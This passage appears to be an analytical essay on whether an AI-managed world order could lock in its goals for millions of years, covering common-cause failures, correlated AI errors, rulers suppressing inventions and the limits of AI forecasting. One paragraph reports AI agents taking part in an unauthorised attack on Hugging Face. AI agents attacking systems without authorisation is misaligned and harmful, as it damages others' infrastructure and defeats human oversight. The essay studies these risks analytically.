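Copying gives excellent protection against local accidents. Suppose that an order keeps everything it needs at each of ten sites, and that each site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

0.01^10 = 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000,000

Such a loss would happen about once in a period seven billion times the present age of the universe. Even if a destroyed site took ten years to replace, the chance that all ten were out of action at any given moment would be only about 4 in 100 billion.

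But if one in every hundred of these losses has a cause that destroys all the sites together, the yearly risk of losing everything is at least 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. Adding ten more sites would barely reduce it. At that rate, the order would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

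Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of the plant's backup generators by flooding either the generators or the electrical equipment they needed.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that digital error correction, which uses extra copies of data to repair damage, assumes that errors are independent, whereas a meteor hitting a computer would damage all its data at once. They propose storing copies far apart. This works against meteors, earthquakes and fires, which have a limited reach, but not against a fault that every copy contains. For example, in July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around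 the world.

Physical supplies could also be a common cause of failure. Copying an AI takes minutes, but the copy needs chips, and chips wear out. Today a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones. An order that had a thousand copies of its AI but relied on one region for chips would be far less protected than it appeared. The paper does say that an institution would need to spread out its resources as well as its software. That would mean duplicating mines, factories and power stations, which is much more expensive than storing data.

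Cost may not be a serious obstacle. In an online reply to a reader, Finnveden argues that an institution with AGI would be rich enough to spend a lot on preventing very bad but unlikely events. He makes an exception for one that cared less about the future simply because it was further away.

### When identical systems agree on a mistake

Disasters force people to make decisions they have not faced before, and an AI-run order might check such decisions by asking several systems and taking a majority vote. If three AI judges each get 1 per cent of cases wrong at random, the majority will be wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000. But if the three are identical and all misjudge the same 1 per cent of cases, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer in every one of those cases.

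Finnveden and colleagues accept that voting removes only uncorrelated errors. They would give copies of the original AI different summaries of a situation, with the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss the result. Less-informed copies would also question better-informed ones. These measures should catch mistakes that depend on what a system has recently learned, but they may miss those the original AI already had.

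Using several different designs would help more, though perhaps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent faults would explain, which can happen when people working separately find the same parts of a problem difficult.

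Using different designs also makes it harder to freeze a goal. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if separate parts of an institution each keep their own understanding of its values, those understandings may drift apart and bring the parts into conflict. They therefore lean towards a central source that interprets the goal for everyone. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several sources that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. The founders would still have to decide how different to make those sources, since nearly identical ones could share a fault and very different ones might disagree about what the founders wanted.

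### Shocks from the machines themselves

AI systems could also cause the disasters they are meant to manage. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not cover AI that would act this way, because they assume that an institution can already make AI pursue the institution's goals. If that assumption failed, extra copies of the AI would make matters worse, because each would be another possible attacker.

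A harmful program might also evolve and spread without anyone designing it, as biological viruses do. The authors think an institution could make this very unlikely. Biological viruses evolve because copying errors create variation for natural selection to act on, and digital error correction could reduce such errors almost to zero. AI systems would still vary because they would have different experiences, but the institution could reset them often and look for any fault that seemed to be copying itself.

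Even loyal AI systems could cause an accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the vacuum of space and everything else with it. The authors think there are few actions of this kind and that an institution could be very careful about them without giving up much. They say their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution is hacking. A hack might cause worldwide trouble when power is centralised but only local trouble when it isn't.

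There is good reason to doubt that a single world order would be safer than many separate ones. When the southern Maya kingdoms broke up, some northern cities kept growing. A bad command from a world government's central AI could reach every city on Earth within seconds, and no other government would be left to help or take over. A world government could reduce this danger by letting regions refuse central commands, but it would then have to accept that a region might refuse for its own reasons.

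A world order might prevent wars between states. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 this century, ten times his figure for all natural risks. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and AI that does not share human goals 1 in 10. These estimates are for the present world, not one controlled by a single institution. But they suggest that the founders of such an order should worry much more about its weapons and its AI than about natural risks such as volcanoes.

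### What survives, and for whom

Suppose an order gets 80 per cent of its electricity from solar panels and the rest from nuclear plants, and a giant eruption halves the sunlight for three years. The electricity supply falls to 60 per cent of normal, so the order must either cut its use by 40 per cent or have stored enough to cover 1.2 years of normal use. It could make the cut by switching off some of its machines and restarting them when the dust cleared.

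*Summary of The Precipice*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a supervolcanic eruption could starve billions of people because the world has only about six months of food reserves. Ord thinks the main danger would be cooling, which would shorten the growing season. An AI-run order could prepare by storing several years of food or finding ways to produce it without sunlight, but its machines would not need either to survive.

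Finnveden and colleagues write that pandemics are "not a threat" to an AI civilisation because it would not need people to keep it running. They also expect future technology to make pandemics much easier to control. Without such technology, the order might still survive a plague that killed most of the people it governed.

Whether the order would then have kept its goal depends on the goal. The paper's examples of goals an institution might preserve include making decisions democratically and ensuring that people honour a particular religion. An AI could protect the text of a democratic constitution through any disaster, but the constitution would have little meaning without voters. An AI told only to keep a ban on certain weapons could continue even if no people survived. So an order that exists to serve people has to protect both its machines and its people, who are much harder to copy.

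### Shocks too small to end civilisation

Ord's estimate leaves out most of the disasters that have brought down governments, because they came nowhere near ending civilisation. A supervolcanic eruption releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, and Ord puts the chance of one in the next century at about 1 in 200. At that rate, an order that lasted a million years would face about 50 such eruptions. He thinks only about one in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe, but each of the others could still ruin harvests and force a government to decide who gets food.

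Smaller shocks are much more common. Under the Ptolemies, Egypt experienced a large volcanic eruption about every 17 years on average, and in many countries a serious drought comes at least once a decade. We cannot tell from an argument about extinction whether the same rulers and rules would survive hundreds of thousands of such events.

Finnveden and colleagues can reply that loyal AGI soldiers would not join a hungry population in a revolt against the rulers of a frozen order. But their argument about ordinary disasters then depends on AI staying loyal for as long as the order lasts. They consider this somewhat less certain than the claim that the order's machines could survive.

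A disaster could also weaken the order's hold on power without destroying the order itself. Suppose a world government has 1,000 units of military strength and its possible opponents have 10. If a solar storm disables 99.5 per cent of the government's machines but only half of its opponents' weapons, each side is left with 5. The government might still have perfect copies of its laws and its AI, but it would not be dominant while it rebuilt. To prevent this, it would need to keep a large part of its forces away from whatever could disable the rest.

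### Leaving Earth

In one to two billion years, changes in the sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth, and in seven or eight billion the sun will probably swallow the planet. Machines might last longer than living things, but Finnveden and colleagues think even machines would eventually have to leave. Millions of years should be more than enough time to reach other solar systems. An order whose only goal was survival could settle a few nearby systems and stay in contact, with messages taking a few years to arrive.

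Living in several solar systems would protect the order from asteroids and eruptions, since no single one could affect every system. It would not remove a fault that the settlers took with them. If the colonies were too far apart to check on one another, each would also have to keep its goals stable on its own. Proponents think error correction would make this possible, and that colonies could agree in advance on how to settle any differences if they met again.

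They are less confident about these longer periods. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation, and they give at least a 20 per cent probability that this is feasible. They think aliens are most likely to upset such an order, though a first meeting is probably billions of years away, based on the best models they know of.

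They are more confident about an order lasting millions of years on Earth partly because it could stay there without changing at all. If it stopped all technological progress, its AI would meet few new situations that might alter its goals. But they also point out that an order that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It would have a very long time to restart its research, if its frozen rules allowed it to.

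## Whether technological shocks could be brought to an end

A frozen order that stopped all research would face no new inventions, but it would also keep whatever weaknesses it had at the time. It could instead let research continue until nothing important was left to invent. Either course might spare it the kind of trouble that printing caused the Catholic Church.

### Running out of inventions

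*Technological maturity* is the hypothetical point at which people or machines have invented every major technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it slightly differently in 2013, as having close to the maximum achievable economic productivity and control over nature. The argument for expecting technological shocks to end at maturity is that an invention can only be new once. If the number of important inventions is finite and the search continues, they will eventually run out. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill adds that change should slow down well before then, because the remaining inventions become rarer.

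Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that a mature society's values might settle even if nobody tried to freeze them. This would also require that people no longer died of old age, that anyone could easily give AI a lasting goal, and that AI systems were equally capable whatever their goals. No set of values would then have much of an advantage over the others.

Engineers already know the limits in some fields. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends on the temperatures between which it works, and today's best error-correcting codes come close to their theoretical limit. But no theorem lists everything that people might one day want to build.

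An order could therefore believe it had reached maturity when it had not. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the great principles of physics were firmly established. Over the next eleven years physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Albert Einstein published his theory of special relativity. An advanced AI would know far more than Michelson did, but a long period without discoveries would still be weak evidence that none remained. If major inventions came at random, once every 1,000 years on average, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of none in a given 500 years, but about 1,000 would still be expected in a million years.

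Old inventions can also have new effects when people combine them. Steel boxes, cranes and lorries were familiar in 1956, when the American haulier Malcom McLean began shipping goods in containers that could move straight from a lorry to a ship. Containers eventually put most dockworkers out of work and moved trade away from old ports. A society with 1,000 basic technologies has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most would be useless, and an AI could check many in advance, but it would also have to predict how people would use them.

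Finnveden and colleagues use "technology" broadly enough to include new ways of organising society. This makes their argument more complete, but it also makes technological maturity much harder to reach, because a society might run out of new machines to invent long before it ran out of new kinds of church, company or political party.

The approach to technological maturity could be more dangerous than any earlier period. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up research so much that society passes through many of the most important technologies within years or decades. He mentions biological weapons that many people could obtain and unusually persuasive new ideologies. Suppose a disruptive technology now arrives every 20 years and a government needs five years to adjust to each one, so it spends about a quarter of its time adjusting. If one arrived every two years, the government would usually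 be adjusting to two or three at once.

AI might also help governments adjust faster, but a young order would face most of these shocks before it had much experience handling any. The prospect of such shocks could itself lead people to create such an order. Finnveden and colleagues point out that leaders who expected several lifetimes of upheaval within a few years might want far more stable institutions simply to stay alive and in power.

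### Staying ahead of every opponent

A dominant institution might be safe from technological shocks even before technology matures. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technology changes who holds power mainly when rivals start out fairly equal, so that a modest advantage can decide the winner. If one coalition already has overwhelming force and as many loyal AI systems as it wants, they find it implausible that an invention would let a powerless group overtake it. For example, if a government is a hundred times as strong as its opponents, an invention that multiplies their strength by ten leaves them with only a tenth of the government's strength.

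This reply is most convincing if the government acquires each technology before its opponents do. It might therefore have to keep developing the best AI itself or forbid anyone to build better AI. A ban could be tempting if the government relied on an older AI design because that design's goals were more stable.

Comparing strength is less useful when a weapon is cheap and extremely destructive, because a small group could use it without matching the government's forces. Finnveden and colleagues accept that preventing this might take extensive surveillance, but they note that any civilisation, frozen or not, would have to guard against such weapons.

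Having a technology first also does not guarantee control over its effects. The Church was an early customer for printing, but that did not help it when Luther found printers of his own. A world government with loyal AI police could stop a modern Luther from taking power. It would find it harder to stop a useful invention from changing people's lives so much that the government's frozen rules no longer suited them.

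### Why some rulers block inventions

Rulers who fear a technology can try to keep it out, even though new technology usually makes a country richer and gives its rulers more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain this with the *political replacement effect*. An invention may enrich a ruler's opponents or create unrest in places he does not know how to control, so he has to weigh a larger income against a greater risk of losing all of it.

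In their model, the ruler decides whether to allow an invention, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. He allows it if

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

Here α is the factor by which the invention multiplies output, μ is the ruler's advantage over a challenger, and γ is the factor by which that advantage grows if he blocks the invention. The term ½ + μ is his chance of keeping power if he allows the invention, and the right-hand side is his chance if he blocks it. Both chances stay between 0 and 1. The final (α − 1) lowers his chance if he blocks the invention, because citizens can get the invention by replacing him.

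Suppose an invention raises output by a fifth (α = 1.2), γ is 2.5, and staying in power without the invention is worth 100 to the ruler.

| Ruler's advantage μ | Chance of keeping power if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Expected value of allowing it | Expected value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 50% | 30% | 60 | 30 |
| 0.3 (partly secure) | 80% | 100% | 96 | 100 |
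| 0.5 (fully secure) | 100% | 100% | 120 | 100 |

Only partly secure rulers block inventions, because rulers who face fierce competition must adopt them to stay popular, and fully secure rulers can enjoy the extra income without risk.

A foreign threat can lead the partly secure ruler to allow an invention he would otherwise block. Suppose he has a 67 per cent chance of avoiding conquest if he blocks the invention and an 80 per cent chance if he allows it, because a richer country can defend itself better. Blocking it is now worth about 67 to him and allowing it about 77.

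Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why countries industrialised at different speeds. British aristocrats were secure enough to tolerate factories. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution. Russia's government also held back railways and industry until it lost the Crimean War in 1856, after which Tsar Alexander II began a large railway programme and freed the serfs. The fears were reasonable, since industrial growth helped cause the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical readings "necessarily speculative", and hindsight makes it easy to decide how secure a ruler must have felt.

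In the model, a fully dominant world government that cared only about income and power would have little reason to block inventions. It would be more tempted to block them while it was still establishing itself, and without foreign rivals it would have less reason to stop doing so. But the rulers in the model have no rules or values they want to preserve. A frozen order that had them might block even an invention that posed no threat to its power. Finnveden and colleagues think technological progress alone is unlikely to change an AI's values, but they say an institution could halt progress anyway if it never wanted to face a dilemma it had not considered in advance.

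### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire adopted guns quickly but did not officially support printing in Turkish until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the difference to how each technology affected the sultan's ability to collect taxes.

Religious scholars told people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made them more willing to pay taxes. In the sixteenth century, for example, the leading jurist Ebussuud ruled that a tithe could be as much as half of the crop, rather than a tenth. The scholars' authority rested partly on teaching in person, and cheap books would have weakened it. If the sultan collected 20 per cent of a taxable surplus of 100, his revenue would be 20. If printing raised the surplus to 110 but reduced his share to 17 per cent, his revenue would fall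 to 18.7, and he would be better off without it. Guns, by contrast, raised his revenue, because they helped him conquer new land and made his tax collectors harder to refuse.

The Ottoman restrictions applied to printing in Arabic characters, which Turkish then used, and not to the press itself. Jewish immigrants set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians set one up in the 1560s, but neither printed in those characters. In 1726 the sultan let İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner print in Turkish on non-religious subjects. By then, according to Coşgel and colleagues, corruption had damaged the scholars' standing, and the sultan relied more on powerful local families for support.

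European rulers depended less on the Church for their authority when printing arrived. They also competed with one another, so a printer banned in one state could move to another. More than 110 European towns had presses by 1480.

Historians disagree about how far, if at all, the sultans suppressed printing. Many books mention a 1485 decree banning it, but nobody has found the text. The historian Kathryn Schwartz traces the belief in a ban partly to early European accounts, in an essay whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). She also objects to asking why the Ottomans were late to adopt printing, because doing so treats Europe's experience as the norm.

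Events after 1726 suggest that a ban was not the only obstacle to printing. Ottoman presses published just 33 books in Turkish during the rest of the century. Continued regulation may partly explain this, but so may weak demand, since perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the population could read even around 1800. The case is good evidence that a large empire can go without a major technology for centuries, but weaker evidence that rulers can achieve this by decree when many of their subjects want the technology.

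### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, published by the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), a local lord bought two and had a swordsmith copy them. Guns were then important in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, to power in 1603. The shoguns tightly restricted who could make and own guns, and they limited foreign trade and travel.

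Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan famous as a country that chose to go back to the sword, partly because its warriors despised a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai. Finnveden and colleagues cite a similar account by Jared Diamond. Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) corrects this picture. Guns were surprisingly common in villages, where peasants used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged crops. For most of the Tokugawa period, people thought of guns as farm tools. In the 1840s, before the American fleet arrived in 1853, they grew anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups and began to see guns as weapons.

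Japan therefore still had guns under the shoguns, but the shoguns had ended the wars in which armies used and improved them. Peace may have held back Japanese weapons as much as any prohibition did. Meanwhile, European and American armies and navies kept developing theirs. The American warships that came to Japan in 1853 included steamships with guns that Japan could not match.

Acemoglu and Robinson see the earlier limits on trade as a cautious way to prolong the regime, and the industrial drive that followed as a response to foreign danger. After the shogunate fell in 1868, its successors carried the drive much further. They abolished the power of the regional lords and left much of industry to a few families close to the government, so Japan could modernise without giving much power to new groups.

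Japan's experience gives some support to the idea that a world order could hold technology back. The Tokugawa regime lasted more than 250 years with limited foreign contact, and an order that governed the whole world would face no foreign fleet. But Japan was only partly closed, and 250 years is very short compared with the millions of years some writers have in mind.

### What stopping would cost a world order

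A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it, so it could go on suppressing technology long after the policy had become harmful. But it would still face natural shocks. If it stopped medical research, it would have only existing medicines to treat new diseases. If it stopped research before finding a way to grow food without sunlight, its people would depend on stored food after a giant volcanic eruption.

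Even an order that did nothing new would gradually change its own conditions by using up resources. Farmers need phosphate, for example, and estimates from the US Geological Survey imply that the deposits now worth mining would last about 300 years at the present rate of use. Poorer deposits could extend the supply to a thousand years or more, and recycling could extend it much further, but either would probably require better methods. An order that planned to stop innovating would first need ways of living that did not use up anything essential.

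It would also have to preserve skills it rarely used. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records and few experienced staff left, and spent years relearning the process. AI could keep much better records, but it would still need working factories and people or machines to run them.

Selective suppression would sacrifice less than a complete stop. An order could continue research on medicine and asteroids while banning new weapons and rival AI. It would have to judge which research was safe before knowing the results, and many discoveries have several uses. Knowing how to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also help someone direct one towards it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving a trusted AI only the skills a project needs, testing it thoroughly, and requiring approval of each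 new design from copies that have spent less time on the subject. This would be slow, but an order without competitors could accept the delay.

An order that stopped research completely could set a date for restarting it in time to leave Earth, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ahead. Its AI would then have to handle many unfamiliar technologies in quick succession, after a very long time with almost no practice.

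## What an AI-managed order could not predict

An AI with so little practice would be safer if it could foresee what each new technology would do. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, which is part of his case that future rulers would face less disruption.

Four things limit any forecast. Small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems such as the weather. Some events have no precedent in the records. Nobody can know a discovery before making it. And people change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast or a policy. More intelligence should help a good deal with rare events and with people's reactions, but it extends forecasts of chaotic systems very little. How much it helps with discoveries depends largely on whether the AI is predicting its own or someone else's.

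### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is *chaotic* if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different ones. Every weather forecast starts with a small error, because no instrument is perfect, and the error then grows roughly exponentially. The forecast stops being useful after a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the starting error, Δ is the largest error the user can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 a day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1°C and can accept 3.2°C has a horizon of ten days, since 0.1 must double five times to reach 3.2. If she cuts the starting error to 0.01°C, the horizon moves to 16.6 days. Every tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days, so extending the horizon by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate.

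In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather can be forecast only a limited time ahead, however small the starting error, as long as it is not zero. Errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Better instruments leave errors only in the smaller features, but those errors spread to larger ones sooner, so each improvement extends the forecast by less. If the first improvement added three days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed six days. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the point at which weather forecasts become random at about 15 days, though scientists still debate the exact limit.

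AI already predicts the weather better than some sceptics thought possible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier estimate that predicting the weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures.

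Hassanzadeh and colleagues think these models do well partly because their training data leave out small, fast features. The models learn the average effect of those features without the rapid error growth that comes with them. The researchers compared four versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version gave useful forecasts for only 2 days, and its tiny errors grew in a way closer to those in physics-based models. Leaving out detail can therefore improve an AI's forecasts, but the small-scale chaos is still present in the atmosphere.

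The same formula allows much longer forecasts in astronomy. Jacques Laskar estimated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years, so a tenfold better measurement extends the forecast by more than eleven million years. An AI-managed order could therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead but not whether the rains will fail the year after next. It could still estimate how often they fail, which may be enough to decide how much grain to store.

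### Storms stronger than any in the records

Over a million years, an order would meet events more extreme than any in its records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI handles such events. They trained 25 copies of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. For five copies, they used all the data. For another five, they removed every period with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above (Category 5 is the strongest). For ten, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean, and for the last five, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms.

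The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The copies trained without strong tropical storms predicted the cyclones' paths well but not their strength. If a storm was already stronger than any in their training data when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. The forecasts showed no sign of this error. These copies predicted ordinary weather as well as the others did, so a manager who checked them on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong. The copies trained without a random quarter of the data did fairly well, which rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause.

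The models had some success when their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. Copies trained without the strong storms of the Western Pacific still predicted that Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms there they did about as well as copies trained on all the data. Training on powerful cyclones outside the tropics did not help, even though their air pressure was just as low, because a different physical process drives them.

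In 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 millimetres of rain across a wide area around Dubai in 12 hours. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the highest figure for that area in their training data was 33. The training data also contained similar storms with as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, which could explain the forecast. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai.

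AI forecasts of strong cyclones have improved quickly, but a model that forecasts strong storms well may still fail on unprecedented ones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, written by the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, reports that the system predicts a storm's path with more than a day's advantage over the best global models, and its strength more accurately than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones and found that those in operational use beat a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

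Planners can also simulate storms that their records lack. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, it turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. An emergency service could rehearse for such a storm without knowing whether or when one would come.

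Both remedies are harder to apply to societies. Nobody has equations for a revolution as reliable as those for moving air, so invented revolutions might be impossible ones. Learning from events elsewhere would also be harder, because a world government that ran every region by the same rules would have fewer different cases to learn from than historians have today.

### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

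In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge. Knowledge strongly influences history, he wrote, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how it will grow, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. For example, a Stone Age prophet who described the wheel well enough to plan for its effects would have invented the wheel. Popper meant this argument to apply to calculating machines as well as to people.

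The argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but not expecting a discovery. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel without knowing how to build them. The argument also applies to what a forecaster will learn, not to what other people will learn. A mathematics teacher can often predict what her pupils will work out next week, because she worked it out years ago.

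A regime that controlled research could have its AI make each discovery in private, study the likely effects, and then release or suppress it. Like a teacher, the regime would already know what its subjects were going to learn, so they would rarely surprise it. But its own research still could, and the AI could not know beforehand how a result might change its understanding of its goals. If the regime stopped research altogether, Popper's argument would mostly not apply, because knowledge would hardly grow. But the regime would also give up the learning that would help it deal with other shocks.

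Forecasts about AI show how badly good forecasters can misjudge discoveries. In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss at 5 per cent proves little, but Astral Codex Ten adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

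A mathematical discovery can itself be a shock. In December 2026, Zvi's *AI #197* described a joint statement by American security agencies on recent advances in cryptography. The government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption, though the details were still unclear. An order that relied on encryption to stop anyone tampering with its AI would be in serious danger if an opponent made such an advance first.

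### People who respond to forecasts

Drivers change their plans in response to a traffic forecast, but a cyclone's path does not depend on whether anyone has predicted it. Suppose 90,000 cars would use a coastal road on a holiday if nobody published a forecast, and 5,000 drivers stay away for every 10,000 cars forecast. If officials forecast 90,000 cars, only 45,000 will come, but if they forecast 60,000, the forecast will be correct.

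In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, as long as their response changes smoothly with the number announced. If the response jumps, there may be no correct forecast to announce. For example, if 80,000 cars come whenever the forecast is below 50,000, and only 20,000 come otherwise, every announcement will be wrong. An AI that knew people's reactions well could find the right number where one exists. It could also keep its forecasts secret, though people would still see what the government did and respond to that.

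Policies raise a similar difficulty, which economists call the *Lucas critique*. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may break down when a government tries to exploit it, because the pattern depended on what people expected the government to do. For example, tax records might show that 95 per cent of people pay in full and that inspectors catch very few cheats. If the government dismissed the inspectors to save money, more people would cheat because they would no longer expect to be caught. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and how they form expectations, because these should change less than behaviour does when policy changes.

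An order with frozen rules would have an advantage in prediction, because its records would describe how people behave under the rules still in force. It would lose that advantage when a shock forced it to try something new. After centuries without rationing, for instance, its AI would have no recent evidence of how people hoard, share or cheat when food is short.

Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, doubts that anyone, voter or expert, can steer a modern society. People react to one another's choices, and rules also affect one another, so a small change can turn a good set of rules into a bad one. He calls deliberate reform of the whole system "hopeless". This seems too strong, since many central banks kept inflation low for decades, though largely by correcting their errors after the event. Gaus accepts that a government with only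 one concern might have enough control over it. If so, an order whose only aim was to keep one family in power would have an easier task than one that had to look after health, justice and prosperity together.

AI forecasts may already be changing what they predict. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says that customers use its AI when deciding what to trade, and that this is probably having a small effect on markets.

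### How well AI forecasts lives and events

For years, the best-known evidence that people's lives are hard to predict came from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They recruited 160 teams to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could use almost 13,000 pieces of information from earlier surveys. The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

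Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. They concluded in 2024 that some causes arose after the last survey or were not covered by it, and that the study had too few families to learn from. A more capable AI could make better use of the data, but the data would still not include events that had yet to happen. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had more success in 2023 with Danish records of people's work, income and health. Their AI correctly predicted whether a person would die within four years about 78 per cent of the time, in a test group in which about half did. But death has clear medical warning signs, so this result does not show that AI could now predict evictions.

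Rulers mostly need totals, in which individual surprises tend to cancel out. They can plan how many schools to build without knowing which child will fail. But surprises do not cancel out in a crowd like the one Granovetter described, where one person's decision can determine whether everyone protests.

AI has become much better at forecasting public events. On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The questions spanned about four months and covered topics such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

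In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

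The superforecasters had last made predictions for this comparison in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that no human or AI entrant had clearly beaten the market price supplied with the question.

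Live contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems avoid relying on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's score for each season in which Metaculus compared the two sides. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
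| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the professionals individually ranked above every AI. Contests on future events are more trustworthy than tests on past ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, warns that an AI tested on the past may come across the answers while searching for information.

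These contests do not test the forecasts that an order's managers would need most. A ruler facing a plague wants to know what will happen if he closes the ports. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind, and Astral Codex Ten reports that in late 2026 experts still thought it was worse at them than superforecasters were. Nobody has had time to test AI's forecasts over decades. Its methods may also suit familiar events best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes much of AI's success to its speed in researching how often similar things have happened, and that speed helps much less when nothing similar has happened.

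### Preparing without predicting

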